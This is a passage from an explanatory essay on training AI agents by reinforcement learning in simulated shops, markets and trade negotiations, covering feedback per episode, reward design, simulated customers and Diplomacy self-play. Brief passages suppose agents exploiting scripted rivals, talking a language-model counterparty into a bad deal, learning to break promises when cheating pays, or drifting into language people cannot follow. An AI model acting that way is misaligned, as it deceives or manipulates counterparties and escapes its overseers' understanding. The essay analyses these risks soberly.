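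Long attempts are also more likely to be interrupted by a breakdown. If a server has a 1% chance of failing in any hour, about 30% of 36-hour attempts will be interrupted. SMB Bench can resume from any completed morning, so the researchers recovered 20 interrupted evaluation runs instead of restarting them.

Training can also make episodes take longer. When Bansal and colleagues used dollar profit as the reward, the model's output grew from 4,181 to 10,506 tokens per call over six updates. At the assumed speed, this would lengthen a simulated quarter from about eight hours to about 19. The last two updates started from earlier mornings, which may explain part of the increase. SMB Bench's clock stops while the model writes, so the extra text didn't affect the simulated business unless it hit the per-call limit and ended the episode.

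### One bit per episode

A model can practise for decades of simulated time and still learn little if each episode provides little feedback. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues this in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He measures feedback in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

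Before RL, a language model learns by predicting the next token in existing text. It gets feedback on every token, which Ord estimates is worth about 3 bits for most of this stage. Under a pass-or-fail reward, the model has to produce an entire episode before it gets any feedback, and then receives at most one bit. The exact maximum depends on its success rate, p:

bits per episode = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

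At a 50% success rate, this gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 bit. At 2%, it gives 0.113 + 0.029, or about 0.14 bits, because nearly every attempt fails and another failure adds little information. The model then needs about seven episodes to get as much information as one episode provides at 50%. Success rates near 100% have the same problem. At 99%, an episode provides only 0.08 bits, so turning a good agent into a very reliable one is slow.

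Longer episodes spread this information over more text. Ord uses 10,000 tokens as a rough length for a hard reasoning problem and guesses a million for a software task that would take a person an hour and a half. The estimate for an SMB Bench quarter uses the Qwen3.8 figures above.

| Episode | Tokens written | Most bits per million tokens at 50% success | At 2% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard reasoning problem | 10,000 | 100 | 14 |
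| Software task of 1.5 human hours | 1 million | 1 | 0.14 |
| SMB Bench quarter | 3.2 million | 0.31 | 0.04 |

By comparison, predicting a million tokens of existing text provides about 3 million bits on Ord's estimate.

Ord quotes the software entrepreneur Steve Newman's point that an agent training on month-long projects would learn slowly, because it would get only one bit of feedback a month. This is a serious problem in a live business, where the main constraint is the month of waiting. A simulator can run through a month in a few hours and run thousands of months at once, so the main constraint becomes the computing needed to produce the text.

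The argument puts an upper limit on how much information the model receives, but some bits are more useful than others. Ord acknowledges that a lot of internet text teaches a model nothing useful, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, while success or failure at a task is nearly always relevant. A model that already knows a lot about business may also need only a little feedback to change its behavior. In SMB Bench's training run, 64 attempts with success rates between 19% and 50% provided at most about 56 bits. Afterwards, the model withdrew customer protection much less often, although one bad quarter accounts for much of the difference.

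Ord suspects that the small amount of information a model gets from RL mainly limits how broadly it improves. On this view, a model can become very good at the tasks it practises without improving much at others. If he's right, a model trained on long business episodes might mostly learn to run one simulated shop.

### Getting more signal from each episode

A trainer can score an episode more than once. After every half-day window, StoreBench calculates the shop's wealth, which includes unsold stock at the low price it would fetch in a clearance. The change in wealth can serve as a reward, giving an agent 60 rewards in a 30-day episode. If W₀ is the wealth at the start and W₆₀ the wealth at the end, the rewards add up like this:

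(W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₁) + … + (W₆₀ − W₅₉) = W₆₀ − W₀

GRPO gives every decision in an attempt the same credit, so adding up the 60 rewards and training on the total provides no more information than a single reward for the whole episode. The separate rewards help only if the algorithm credits each decision with the rewards that come after it.

Even then, a good decision can look bad for weeks, because an order for jackets, for example, costs money now and brings in sales later. Raghuvanshi and colleagues warn that an algorithm that is based only on cash and gives more weight to early rewards would teach the agent to sell its stock without replacing it. Counting the stock as part of the shop's wealth reduces this problem.

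Other intermediate scores require a judgment about whether an unfinished episode is going well. *RAPID* (2025), which presents a training method for small language models, omits such scores for mathematics and coding because predicting whether an unfinished answer will be correct is hard. Predicting the outcome of a half-finished business year is probably harder. In SMB Bench's onion experiment, the daily scores rose while the quarter's profit fell.

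Profit as a reward can also provide more information than pass or fail. Ord notes that a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but he doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. Profit did solve the early problem in StoreBench, where the official score gave the same business mark, zero, to every shop that did badly enough. Raghuvanshi and colleagues extended the scale below zero so that a small loss scored better than a large one, and the model began to learn.

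But a profit figure also includes luck. A standard formula from information theory gives the most that such a figure can reveal about the agent's decisions, if both the effects of the decisions and the luck follow bell curves:

bits per episode = ½ × log₂(1 + variance due to decisions ÷ variance due to luck)

If decisions and luck account for equal shares of the variance in profit, an agent can learn at most half a bit about its decisions from the profit. Decisions would have to account for three times as much of the variance as luck for the profit to provide one bit. An agent can therefore learn less from an exact profit figure in a noisy market than from a reliable pass or fail.

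Branching removes some of the luck and needs less text for each reward. SMB Bench's continuations last 5 to 30 mornings instead of 90, so each pass-or-fail result takes one-eighteenth to one-third as many tokens. Each continuation still provides at most one bit of information, and only about decisions made after the branch.

Better algorithms and cheaper models may also make up for scarce feedback. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord was pessimistic about this, based on OpenAI's chart for o1, its first reasoning model. Letting the model use 100 times more computation to answer raised its score on a mathematics competition from roughly 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more computation for RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL computation. Ord thinks this fits the low information in RL rewards.

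Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) urges caution about this figure because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the chart's horizontal axis and Ord had few data points. Algorithms also improve. In one study, performance rose more than twice as steeply with computation under a newer RL method as under GRPO. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. If that applied to shopkeeping, a simulated year that costs $185 today would cost between $19 and $37 twelve months from now.

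This evidence weakens Ord's forecast of what RL will cost, but a pass-or-fail reward still provides at most one bit per episode, however cheap the episode is. Cheaper episodes also do little for a live shop, where the main problem is the three months of waiting.

### How many quarters it takes to detect an improvement

Luck also makes it hard to tell whether training has worked. In the SMB Bench test, the trained model earned $1,489 more per quarter than the untrained one, with a standard error of $1,133. Each model ran 12 quarters. Suppose those quarters were independent and the true difference really is $1,489. The number of quarters that each model would need for an 80% chance of detecting it, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, is:

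quarters per model = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s₁² + s₂²) ÷ D²

Here D is the true difference, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two models' quarterly profits. Bansal and colleagues report standard errors of $767 and $834 for the two averages. Multiplying each by √12 gives standard deviations of about $2,657 and $2,889, so the answer is:

7.84 × (2,657² + 2,889²) ÷ 1,489² ≈ 55

If each model ran one live firm, the test would take 55 quarters, or nearly 14 years. It would take more than 27 years if the models took turns running a single firm.

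The real number is probably higher, because the reported errors measure only how much results vary among quarters of the same type, such as those with a supplier shock, and not the differences between types. A live firm can't arrange to have equal numbers of each type, as a researcher can in a simulator. Using the full spread of the 24 published results raises the requirement to about 120 quarters per model, or 30 years.

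Running many firms in parallel shortens the wait. If 55 firms used each model and their luck were independent, one quarter would be enough on the lower estimate. But firms in the same trade share weather, fuel prices and suppliers. Suppose the trained model runs 55 firms in one city, the untrained model runs 55 in another, and the profits of firms in the same city have a correlation of 0.1. The average for each city is then only as reliable as the average of about nine independent firms:

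55 ÷ (1 + 54 × 0.1) ≈ 8.6

Adding more firms cannot raise this number above ten. Running both models in each city removes most of the problem, because a cold spring then affects both groups. The result still applies only to that one quarter, and a calm quarter would show little about how the models handle a failing supplier.

A simulator can give both models the same random events. If their results then had a correlation of 0.9, about six quarters per model would be enough instead of 55. The published SMB Bench results show no such benefit when runs last a full quarter. Pairing quarters by type and random seed gives a standard error of about $1,290, slightly higher than the reported $1,133. In one supplier-shock pair, the trained model did $10,731 better, but in another it did $6,025 worse. The models' choices are partly random, and over 90 days a few different orders can probably affect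 the results more than the random events the two runs share.

Shorter continuations have less time to drift apart. Bansal and colleagues ran continuations from 24 shared starting points on day 60 and found that better instructions produced a gain of $959, with a standard error of $332. With that much variation, about ten pairs of continuations could detect a difference of $1,489 if the whole difference appears in the last 30 days. If only a third of it does, detecting it would take about 84 pairs, which is still around half as many simulated days as 55 full quarters per model. A live firm can't go back to day 60, so its owner would need more firms or more years.

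## Whether customers, suppliers and markets can be imitated

A simulator that can simulate a quarter in nine hours helps only if its customers and suppliers behave roughly like real ones. Shops keep detailed sales records that could be replayed, but like an archive of old emails, they show only how people responded to what was actually done.

### What sales records leave out

Suppose a shop has always charged $10 for an item that costs it $6, and sells 100 a week. The agent has to work out whether charging $12 would earn more.

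| Price | Weekly sales | Weekly profit |
|---|---|---|
| $10 (recorded) | 100 | $400 |
| $12, if few customers mind | 90 | $540 |
| $12, if many go elsewhere | 60 | $360 |

Both guesses about sales at $12 fit the records, which contain no sales at that price. Raising the price to $12 pays off if at least 67 people still buy. An agent trained in a simulator that assumes 90 sales will learn to raise the price, and an agent trained in one that assumes 60 will learn to keep the current price. Each agent has learned only what the builder guessed about the shop's customers.

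Trying $12 in the real shop shows how many people buy at that price, but not how many would buy at others. Suppose 90 people buy. A straight line through the two known points gives sales of 150 − 5 × price. A curve on which each 1% rise in price cuts sales by about 0.58% passes through the same points. At $30, the line predicts no sales, while the curve predicts 53 sales and a profit of $1,272. On the curve, profit keeps growing without limit as the price rises, so an agent trained on it would learn to charge absurd prices. A forecaster might never ask about $30, but training pushes the agent toward whatever price scores best, which may be where the equation is most wrong.

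Records that contain several prices can also mislead. A shop that charges $90 for coats in December and $60 in July will probably sell more at the higher price because of the weather. Changing prices at random would separate the effect of price from that of the weather, but it requires a live shop and an owner willing to lose some money.

Sales records leave out demand that a shop couldn't meet. If 80 people want an item and the shelf holds 50, the shop records 50 sales. An agent that mistakes this for the demand will order 50 again, sell out again and see its estimate confirmed. Empty shelves can also hide the effect of prices. If 80 people would buy at $10 and 60 at $12, a shelf of 50 sells out at both prices, so price appears not to affect demand.

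Hourly sales records help estimate demand for a product that sold out. If a shop is open for 16 hours and sells five units an hour until the shelf is empty after ten hours, that rate suggests a demand of 80 for the day. The estimate assumes that the evening would have been as busy as the morning. It also ignores customers who bought a substitute, whose purchases make demand for the substitute look too high.

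### Markets that react to the agent

Replay works when the agent is too small to have affected the recorded events. Investors test strategies by paper trading, making pretend trades at real prices. If a program pretends to buy 100 shares of a stock that trades millions of shares a day, the recorded price is close to what it would have paid. An order for half the day's volume would use up the lowest-priced offers and alert other traders, so the recorded prices would no longer apply.

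A shop has no effect on the weather, public holidays or tariffs, so a builder of a simulated shop can copy these from real records. But customers, suppliers and rivals react to what the shop does, and they may change their habits if it tries a new strategy.

The economist Robert Lucas made this point about national economies in 1976. *Economic World Model* (2026), a review of economic modelling, describes how early forecasters estimated equations for the economy from past data and used them to analyse policy. Lucas objected that people's behaviour had depended on the policies of the time and would change under new ones. His objection, known as the Lucas critique, encouraged economists to start from people's preferences, constraints and expectations and work out how they would respond to each policy.

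The same thing can happen in a shop. Suppose it cuts its price to $8 for one week a year and sells 300 items that week, for a profit of $600. An agent trained on this record will hold a sale every week. Customers soon come to see $8 as the normal price, and if the shop then sells only 120 items a week, its weekly profit is $240. The record of how customers responded to the sale was accurate, but they responded that way because sales were rare.

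In *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, Xu (2026) measured how badly simulators learned from data can fail in this way. Xu trained neural networks to predict what would happen next in artificial economies. These economies were dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, a standard type of economic model in which households and firms plan ahead. Under familiar conditions, the networks' errors were between 0.004 and 0.08, on a scale adjusted for how much the economic variables normally vary. After extreme shocks, five standard deviations from normal, the errors of the most flexible networks rose to between 3 and 4, a failure that tests on familiar data alone would not have revealed.

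A successful agent also changes its market if the developer sells it to many shops. Suppose it has learned to charge 5% less than its cheapest rival, which worked well in training because rivals rarely responded. Two copies will keep undercutting each other, and ten cuts take the price from $10 to $5.99, which is below cost. Many copies might also pick the same reliable supplier and exhaust its stock. Neither problem appears in a simulator that runs only one copy of the agent.

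### Fitted equations and scripted rivals

Builders have four main ways to create the other side of the market, and many simulators combine them.

| Method | What determines the other side's behaviour | How it responds to a new strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted equations | A formula with numbers estimated from data | Only in ways the formula includes |
| Scripted rivals | Fixed rules, such as "charge 5% less than the typical price" | Prices may change, but the rules don't |
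| Language models | A model with instructions to play a customer or supplier | Flexibly, but not necessarily as a person would |
| Learning agents | Programs that adjust their own strategies | By adapting, possibly in ways nobody planned |

Equations are the easiest to tie to data. For SMB Bench, the simulated produce wholesaler, Bansal and colleagues fitted hourly demand and the effect of empty shelves to FreshRetailNet-50K, a public dataset. They drew on US Department of Agriculture reports for prices and freight, and on University of California guides for how long produce keeps. These sources make the everyday conditions plausible, but the shopper data can't support the simulation's rule for how restaurants react to short deliveries.

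A simulation can include scripted competitors that respond to the agent's prices. Business Arena, Alibaba's simulated export market, has 60 of them, in ten types. A "price leader" charges 95% of its competitors' median price, and 92% at the height of a festival. A "new entrant" charges 82% of the median until it has 50 orders, then charges 5% above its costs. Most of the sellers are small, as in a real online marketplace. However, they always follow their rules, so an agent can learn to predict them far more accurately than it could predict human merchants.

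Pan and colleagues used the scripts described earlier to look for quirks in this market. Careful pricing was profitable, as a merchant would expect. A script that charged close to the purchase price took 573 orders and lost more than half its starting capital.

Some other tests are less reassuring. A script that ignored supplier relationships finished with $105,382, slightly more than one that used them sensibly ($104,904), so the simulated market hardly rewards attention to these relationships, which many merchants value. When disruptions hit products, suppliers or routes, a script that waited for corroborating evidence finished only $195 ahead of one that ignored the disruptions, and $220 behind one that always reacted. Pan and colleagues conclude that competent behaviour consistently leads to better outcomes across the mechanisms they tested, but these two tests don't support that.

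The market's clues may also be too reliable. A script that used the public evidence correctly could rank the opportunities almost perfectly, with a 0.972 correlation to the hidden truth. The researchers had adjusted the search-trend data to correlate with hidden demand, so an agent trained there could learn to trust such data too much.

Such tests cover only the shortcuts the researchers thought of, but RL can find others. Pan and colleagues also ran all 15 models in the same version of the market and leave open whether the ranking would hold in a different one.

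### Language models as customers

Language models, unlike equations, can play customers who ask questions, haggle and complain. Several research groups have compared the models with real people.

The most detailed comparison uses τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer-service requests for an airline and a shop. A language model normally plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer instead, on 165 tasks, and compared them with 31 models. The agent was the same throughout. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with models, most of which made its job easier. The figures for GPT-4o, an older model, show some of the differences:

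| Share of the customer's messages | Real people | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Trying a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Models playing customers also tended to give all the relevant details at once, whereas a person might just ask for help with a return. An agent that practises on such customers gets little experience of asking for missing details or calming an angry customer.

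Zhou and colleagues scored how closely models imitate customers from 0 to 100, combining six measures: style, how customers give information, requests for clarification, reactions to errors, the agent's success rate and the customers' ratings of the agent. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Outside the GPT series, more capable models weren't reliably more lifelike, so newer models won't necessarily do better. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people scored between 46.9 and 67.2. In a small trial, Zhou's team added their findings about real customers to GPT-5-mini's instructions, and its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

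The comparison is also limited by its human participants, who were playing a role for pay and were mostly English speakers in the US. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do τ-bench's shop tasks. They found that the agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. With simulated customers, the agent's scores were too high on moderately difficult tasks and too low on hard ones, so a developer can't correct them by subtracting a fixed amount. The simulated customers were the least reliable stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

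For a shop, it matters more whether simulated customers buy what real ones would. Li, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *SimGym*, tested this at Shopify, whose software runs online shops. They took 50 shops that had shown real visitors two designs of their website, and sent 600 simulated shoppers to browse the same designs. They then compared how much the change in design affected how often real and simulated shoppers put something in their basket. They had built the simulated shoppers' profiles, including traits such as price sensitivity, from records of each shop's earlier visitors.

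| What the simulated shopper had | Shops where the direction was right | Correlation with the real change |
|---|---|---|
| Full profile and memory of the visit | 77% | 0.55 |
| Full profile, no memory | 42% | 0.00 |
| Shopping goal, no profile | 44% | 0.02 |
| Only a product to look for | 51% | −0.14 |

Guessing would be right about half the time, so only the full version was useful. Allowing for the margin of error, its accuracy is between 66% and 87%. A correlation of 0.55 means the predictions account for about 30% of the variation in the real changes (0.55²). That is enough to help a merchant choose which designs to test on real visitors, and the simulation takes minutes instead of weeks.

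Simulated shoppers are a weaker basis for training, because an agent that tries a hundred designs and keeps the one they like best will tend to pick a design that the simulation overrates. Li and colleagues also excluded shops where price changes might have affected the result. Their simulated shoppers can provide some evidence about a new page layout, but the study doesn't show whether they would respond correctly to a price of $12.

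Shopper models may improve if they learn from whole visits instead of single clicks. Tang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior*, worked with 5,274 recorded shopping sessions. They argue that a model trained to copy each next action also copies accidental scrolls, and that it can end up browsing far too much or too little over a whole session. They used RL to train a model with a reward that compares complete sessions. One part of the reward counts each type of action, such as clicks and purchases:

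reward = −sum over action types of |simulated count − real count| ÷ (real count + 0.1)

If the real shopper clicked on four items and bought one, and the simulated shopper clicked on eight and bought none, this part of the reward is −(4 ÷ 4.1 + 1 ÷ 1.1) ≈ −1.88. A perfect match gives 0. Another part rewards choosing products in the right categories. Tang and colleagues report that their model resembles real shoppers more closely than earlier simulators do. But the real shoppers saw only the prices and pages of the time, so closely matching their sessions doesn't show how they would have behaved if the shop had changed.

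### Markets made of learning agents

A more ambitious proposal is to simulate all the important participants in an economy and let them adapt. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build "economic world models", simulated economies in which prices and other outcomes emerge from the decisions of many agents. At each step, households, firms and banks update their beliefs and choose what to do. The simulator then adjusts their money and stock, calculates new prices and, in the most advanced versions, changes the rules of the market.

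Adding beliefs is important because customers in the model could then notice that a shop holds a sale every week and begin to wait for it, without anyone writing a rule about waiting. This answers the Lucas critique in principle, but the builder still has to decide how customers form beliefs and how fast they learn, and those assumptions can also be wrong.

Han and colleagues also suggest a loop in which agents train in the simulated economy and the improved agents then join it as participants. A developer could use this to see what happens when many copies of one agent compete. Agents that learn mainly from one another may drift towards strategies that no human merchant uses, so developers would have to keep correcting the simulation with real data.

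Han and colleagues sorted 737 papers on simulated economies into six levels, using language models for most of the sorting and checking doubtful cases themselves. The lowest level covers agents with fixed rules, and the highest covers simulations that researchers keep correcting against new real-world data. Most of the papers fell into the lowest three levels, and almost none reached the highest. Markets of learning agents can produce rich behaviour, but there is little evidence so far that it matches the behaviour of real markets.

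### Varying the assumptions

Builders also reply that no single simulator has to be right, because they can change the assumptions from one episode to the next so that the agent has to cope with all of them. Robotics engineers call this domain randomisation. They vary friction, lighting and weights in simulation, hoping that the real world will look to the robot like one more variation.

Suppose that, in the example of the $10 item, 90 people buy at $12 in half of the episodes and 60 in the other half. Each episode lasts ten weeks, and the agent can't tell at the start which kind it is in.

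| Strategy | Profit if 90 buy at $12 | Profit if 60 buy at $12 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always charge $10 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Always charge $12 | $5,400 | $3,600 | $4,500 |
| Try $12 for a week, then keep the better price | $5,400 | $3,960 | $4,680 |

Training on both kinds of episode rewards the agent for testing prices, which training on only one kind would not do because the best price would never change. A test in a real shop would have to last longer, since real sales vary from week to week, but an agent in the habit of testing prices could find the right one even if the builder had misjudged the shop's customers.

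Xu's artificial economies give some evidence that varied training data helps. Xu trained the same networks on the same amount of data, but drew it from many rare conditions and alternative policies. For the more flexible networks, errors after extreme shocks fell by roughly half. Errors under new policies fell by a factor of 10 to 280 in economies where the policy pushed conditions outside their usual range, and by less elsewhere. But these networks only made predictions, and the same economic theory generated both the training data and the test. Real customers may fall outside the range that a shop simulator covers.

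Current business simulators vary less than this reply requires. Raghuvanshi and colleagues use random seeds to vary the events in StoreBench, the simulated clothing shop, but keep the catalogue, the sales history and the hidden state of the market the same. SMB Bench varies more, mixing quarters with forgiving customers and quarters with unforgiving ones.

Bansal and colleagues tested whether models work out if a quarter is unforgiving or normal. They compared how much each of nine models extended its protection of customers between day 14 and day 88 in the two kinds of quarter. The average difference was 1.5 percentage points, and no model reliably extended protection more in the unforgiving quarters. Claude Fable 5.1 extended it more in the normal ones. The measure misses anything a model learned before day 14, and two of the nine had already protected nearly every customer by then.

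In one successful attempt, Gemini 4 Argon protected two of its six customers on day 2. On day 10 it noticed that those two were ordering as much as ever, while orders from the other four had roughly halved, and it protected the other four that morning. Treating the customers differently had let it see what would have happened if it had protected the other four on day 2 as well.

Training on varied episodes could make this kind of behaviour more common, though only for differences that the builder thought to include.

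## Whether a trade negotiation can be imitated

A shop can test a price on hundreds of customers who each decide alone, but a government negotiating a trade agreement faces one counterparty, which takes months to reply, has to satisfy voters and industries at home, and remembers every offer. A simplified version of the negotiation can still run in a container, and is a good place to start because a builder can then add the missing parts one at a time.

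### A bargaining game that fits in a container

Suppose a country called Ardia exports machinery and its neighbour Belland exports beef. Belland charges a 20% tariff (a tax on imports) on Ardia's machines. Ardia's quota admits only 10,000 tonnes of Belland's beef a year. The two governments have ten rounds of offers to agree on a new tariff and a new quota, and if they fail, the current tariff and quota stay in place. Each government knows only its own points.

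| Issue | Option | Points for Ardia | Points for Belland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff on machines | 20% (now) | 0 | 20 |
| | 10% | 40 | 10 |
| | 0% | 80 | 0 |
| Beef quota | 10,000 tonnes (now) | 20 | 0 |
| | 30,000 tonnes | 10 | 40 |
| | 50,000 tonnes | 0 | 80 |

Ardia cares more about the tariff, and Belland cares more about the quota. If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 50 points. If each gives way completely on the issue it cares less about, each gets 80.

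| Outcome | Tariff | Quota | Ardia | Belland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 20% | 10,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Split both issues | 10% | 30,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Trade one issue for the other | 0% | 50,000 | 80 | 80 |
| Hard bargain by Ardia | 0% | 30,000 | 90 | 40 |

An agent can discover the better deal through repeated play. Suppose it plays Ardia eight times against a scripted Belland that accepts any offer worth at least 45 points to Belland. Six games end in the split (50 points for the agent), one in the trade (80) and one without a deal (20), so the average reward is 50 and the standard deviation is 15. Under GRPO, the trade gets an advantage of (80 − 50) ÷ 15 = +2, the failed game gets −2 and the splits get 0, so the update makes the trade more likely. Once half the games end in the trade and half in the split, the average is 65 and each split gets −1, so the agent gradually stops splitting.

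This game has all six properties of the calendar bug, including a grader that only has to add up points. The builder can also draw new point values for every episode, so the agent can't memorise that Belland wants to sell beef. It has to find out what the other side wants, perhaps by offering two packages and comparing the replies.

The agent also adapts to how the scripted side behaves. If the scripted Belland accepted anything better than the 20 points it gets without a deal, the agent would learn to demand the hard bargain, which gives Belland 40. A real government might refuse a deal that looks so lopsided, even if it would gain from signing.

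### Adding the parts of a real deal

Negotiators work under a mandate, the instructions from their government, which can change during the talks. Suppose an election brings a farmers' party to power in Ardia. A zero tariff is now worth only 40 points to Ardia, and a 10% tariff is worth 20. Keeping the quota at 10,000 tonnes is worth 60, and raising it to 30,000 tonnes is worth 30. The trade that looked best a month ago now gives Ardia 40 points, less than the 60 it would get with no deal. Only a zero tariff with a quota of 30,000 tonnes, worth 70 to Ardia and 40 to Belland, still leaves both sides better off than no deal.

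A builder can simulate a government changing course by changing the game's points at a random moment. An agent trained on many such changes would learn to check whether an old offer still makes sense. But the builder would have to guess how often governments change course and in which direction.

Most trade agreements also need approval at home. *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), by the political scientist Robert Putnam, describes this as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with each other, and each also bargains with the legislators, ministries and interest groups at home whose support the deal needs. Putnam called the deals that could win approval at home a country's win-set. A deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap.

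Suppose the points are the original ones, but Ardia's parliament will reject any quota above 30,000 tonnes. The trade worth 80 points to each side is now impossible. Ardia's negotiator can credibly say so and press for the hard bargain, which is worth 90 to Ardia. Putnam saw that a narrow win-set can strengthen a negotiator in this way, which also gives negotiators a reason to exaggerate the opposition at home. If Belland's parliament also rejects any tariff below 10%, the split is the only deal left that improves on the present for both sides. An agent that had learned to avoid splits would then fail to reach that deal.

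Votes are also uncertain. If the trade has a probability p of passing in Ardia, and failure leaves everything as it is, its expected value to Ardia is

80 × p + 20 × (1 − p) = 20 + 60p

A split that is certain to pass is worth 50, so the trade is the better choice only if p is above one half.

A simulator can include a parliament with hidden voting rules, but real talks can change the win-set, the range of deals that could be ratified at home. Putnam's main example was the 1978 Bonn summit, where governments agreed to policies that some of their own officials already wanted but couldn't have pushed through without foreign pressure. To simulate this, a builder would need to know which factions exist in each government and what would bring them together.

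Negotiators also invent new issues during the talks. Ardia might offer to raise the quota by 5,000 tonnes a year for eight years, starting after its next election. Some obstacles are hard to foresee. gCaptain, a shipping news site, mentions that Kenya required imported popcorn to meet a moisture level about half the American one, and that Paraguay had banned American beef since 2003 over mad cow disease. A language model can easily propose a clause about popcorn, but the game's scoring table assigns it no points. The builder could list the clause in advance, but then the negotiators wouldn't have to invent it. An economic model could estimate how a slower quota increase would affect farm incomes, but not how much a minister values being able to say that nothing changed before the vote.

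The builder could instead let a language model play the other government and decide what a new clause is worth. But an agent might then talk the model into a bad deal. Fan and colleagues avoided this problem in E-Commerce Bench by having a program set the suppliers' prices. Such a program can handle little beyond price and quantity, so the builder has to choose between a counterparty that can consider new proposals and one that an agent can't manipulate with words.

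Governments bargain with each other repeatedly, so a promise broken today affects later deals. A simulator can keep a record of broken promises and make the other side more cautious. Suppose Ardia can gain 20 points by quietly obstructing beef imports after signing, at the risk of losing a later deal worth 60 points more than no deal. Cheating raises Ardia's expected score if the chance of losing that deal is below one third. The simulator's builder sets that chance, and so determines whether the agent learns to keep its word or break it.

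Finally, the points are forecasts. The effects of a tariff cut appear over years, as factories open or close. A simulator can calculate ten years of trade in a moment, but only by assuming how firms will respond. How to score a deal from those assumptions is a separate problem.

### A few hundred agreements

Governments conclude too few trade agreements for an agent to learn these missing parts from experience alone. Caroline Freund and Christine McDaniel of the Peterson Institute for International Economics studied 20 US trade agreements. Apollo's *It takes on average 18 months to sign a trade deal* (2025) reproduces their figures.

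| | Average | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch of talks to signing | 18 months | 4 months | 38 months |
| Launch of talks to implementation | 45 months | 18 months | 102 months |

Jordan's agreement was the quickest on both measures. Other countries can take longer than the United States. According to the World Economic Forum (2016), Canada took seven years to reach its agreement with the European Union.

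These figures exclude preparation. *How to Strike Trade Deals in Record Time*, published by WITA, a Washington trade association, estimates that US officials spend six months or more developing their positions with Congress and affected groups before talks begin. When the Trump administration paused new tariffs for 90 days in 2025, it expected to conclude several deals in that time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trade Deals Need More Than Ninety Days* (2025) reports that the administration found negotiations take longer.

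The 20 American agreements took 364 months of talks in all, or about 30 years. Worldwide, the WTO's *Regional Trade Agreements Database* counted 450 agreements in force in June 2026, including 67 that governments had not yet notified. Song and colleagues' coding run gathers 128 attempts in each round, so all 450 agreements would fill only about three and a half rounds, even if they were attempts at the same task.

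Published trade agreements are poor training material. They contain the final terms, but not the offers the other side refused or the reasons a minister gave in private. Collections of agreements in force also omit talks that collapsed, so an agent trained only on them would have no examples of failed negotiations.

### Diplomacy and the drift from human conventions

The board game Diplomacy has been played far more often than treaties have been negotiated. It also provides researchers' best record of what happens when negotiating agents train by playing against copies of themselves. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18. Each turn, the players talk privately in pairs and then all move at once. Promises aren't binding, and one player's army can support another's attack only if their orders match exactly.

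Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA to play a version of Diplomacy without messages. DORA learned entirely by self-play, meaning it played against copies of itself and used no human games. In a two-player variant it beat top human players, with an average score of 78% after a correction for luck. The result was different in the seven-player game, where the researchers put one agent among six copies of another. An agent as good as the others would score about 14.3%. SearchBot, an earlier agent, had learned from human games.

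| One agent | Six opponents | Score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play agent that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play agent that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA had become very good at playing Diplomacy with copies of itself. Two allies have to settle which attacks and which supports, and either arrangement works as long as both expect it. Copies of one agent develop shared conventions during training, but a newcomer with different conventions supports an attack that its ally never makes. Even two DORAs from separate training runs couldn't cooperate well.

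The last two rows matter most for training negotiators. An agent that started from human games and then trained by self-play did far better than SearchBot among human-like players, but still failed among DORAs. Self-play improved whatever conventions the agent began with. A language model already has some human conventions from its training text, so it may have a better starting point than DORA did for practice against copies of itself. But it can still drift from those conventions. In some experiments, agents that talked to each other developed language that people couldn't understand, even though they did well at their task.

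Meta's researchers dealt with the drift by penalising it. In 2022, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, presented Cicero, an agent that plays the full game with messages. During self-play and planning, the method values a policy as

expected score − λ × distance from human play

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the distance comes from a model that imitates human players. As a result, each move gets a probability proportional to

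how often people choose it × e^(expected score ÷ λ)

Suppose people choose a cautious move 80% of the time and a bold one 20% of the time, and the bold move is worth one point more. The agent chooses the bold move 22% of the time with λ = 10, 40% with λ = 1, and 97% with λ = 0.2. A moderate λ lets the agent improve on human play while remaining a partner that people can understand. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports that agents with this kind of penalty predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitators did, and played much better.

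Cicero's planning program chose moves for Cicero and for the player it was talking to, and a language model turned the plan into a message. Meta entered Cicero in 40 online games against 82 people, who didn't know that one player was a program. Cicero scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

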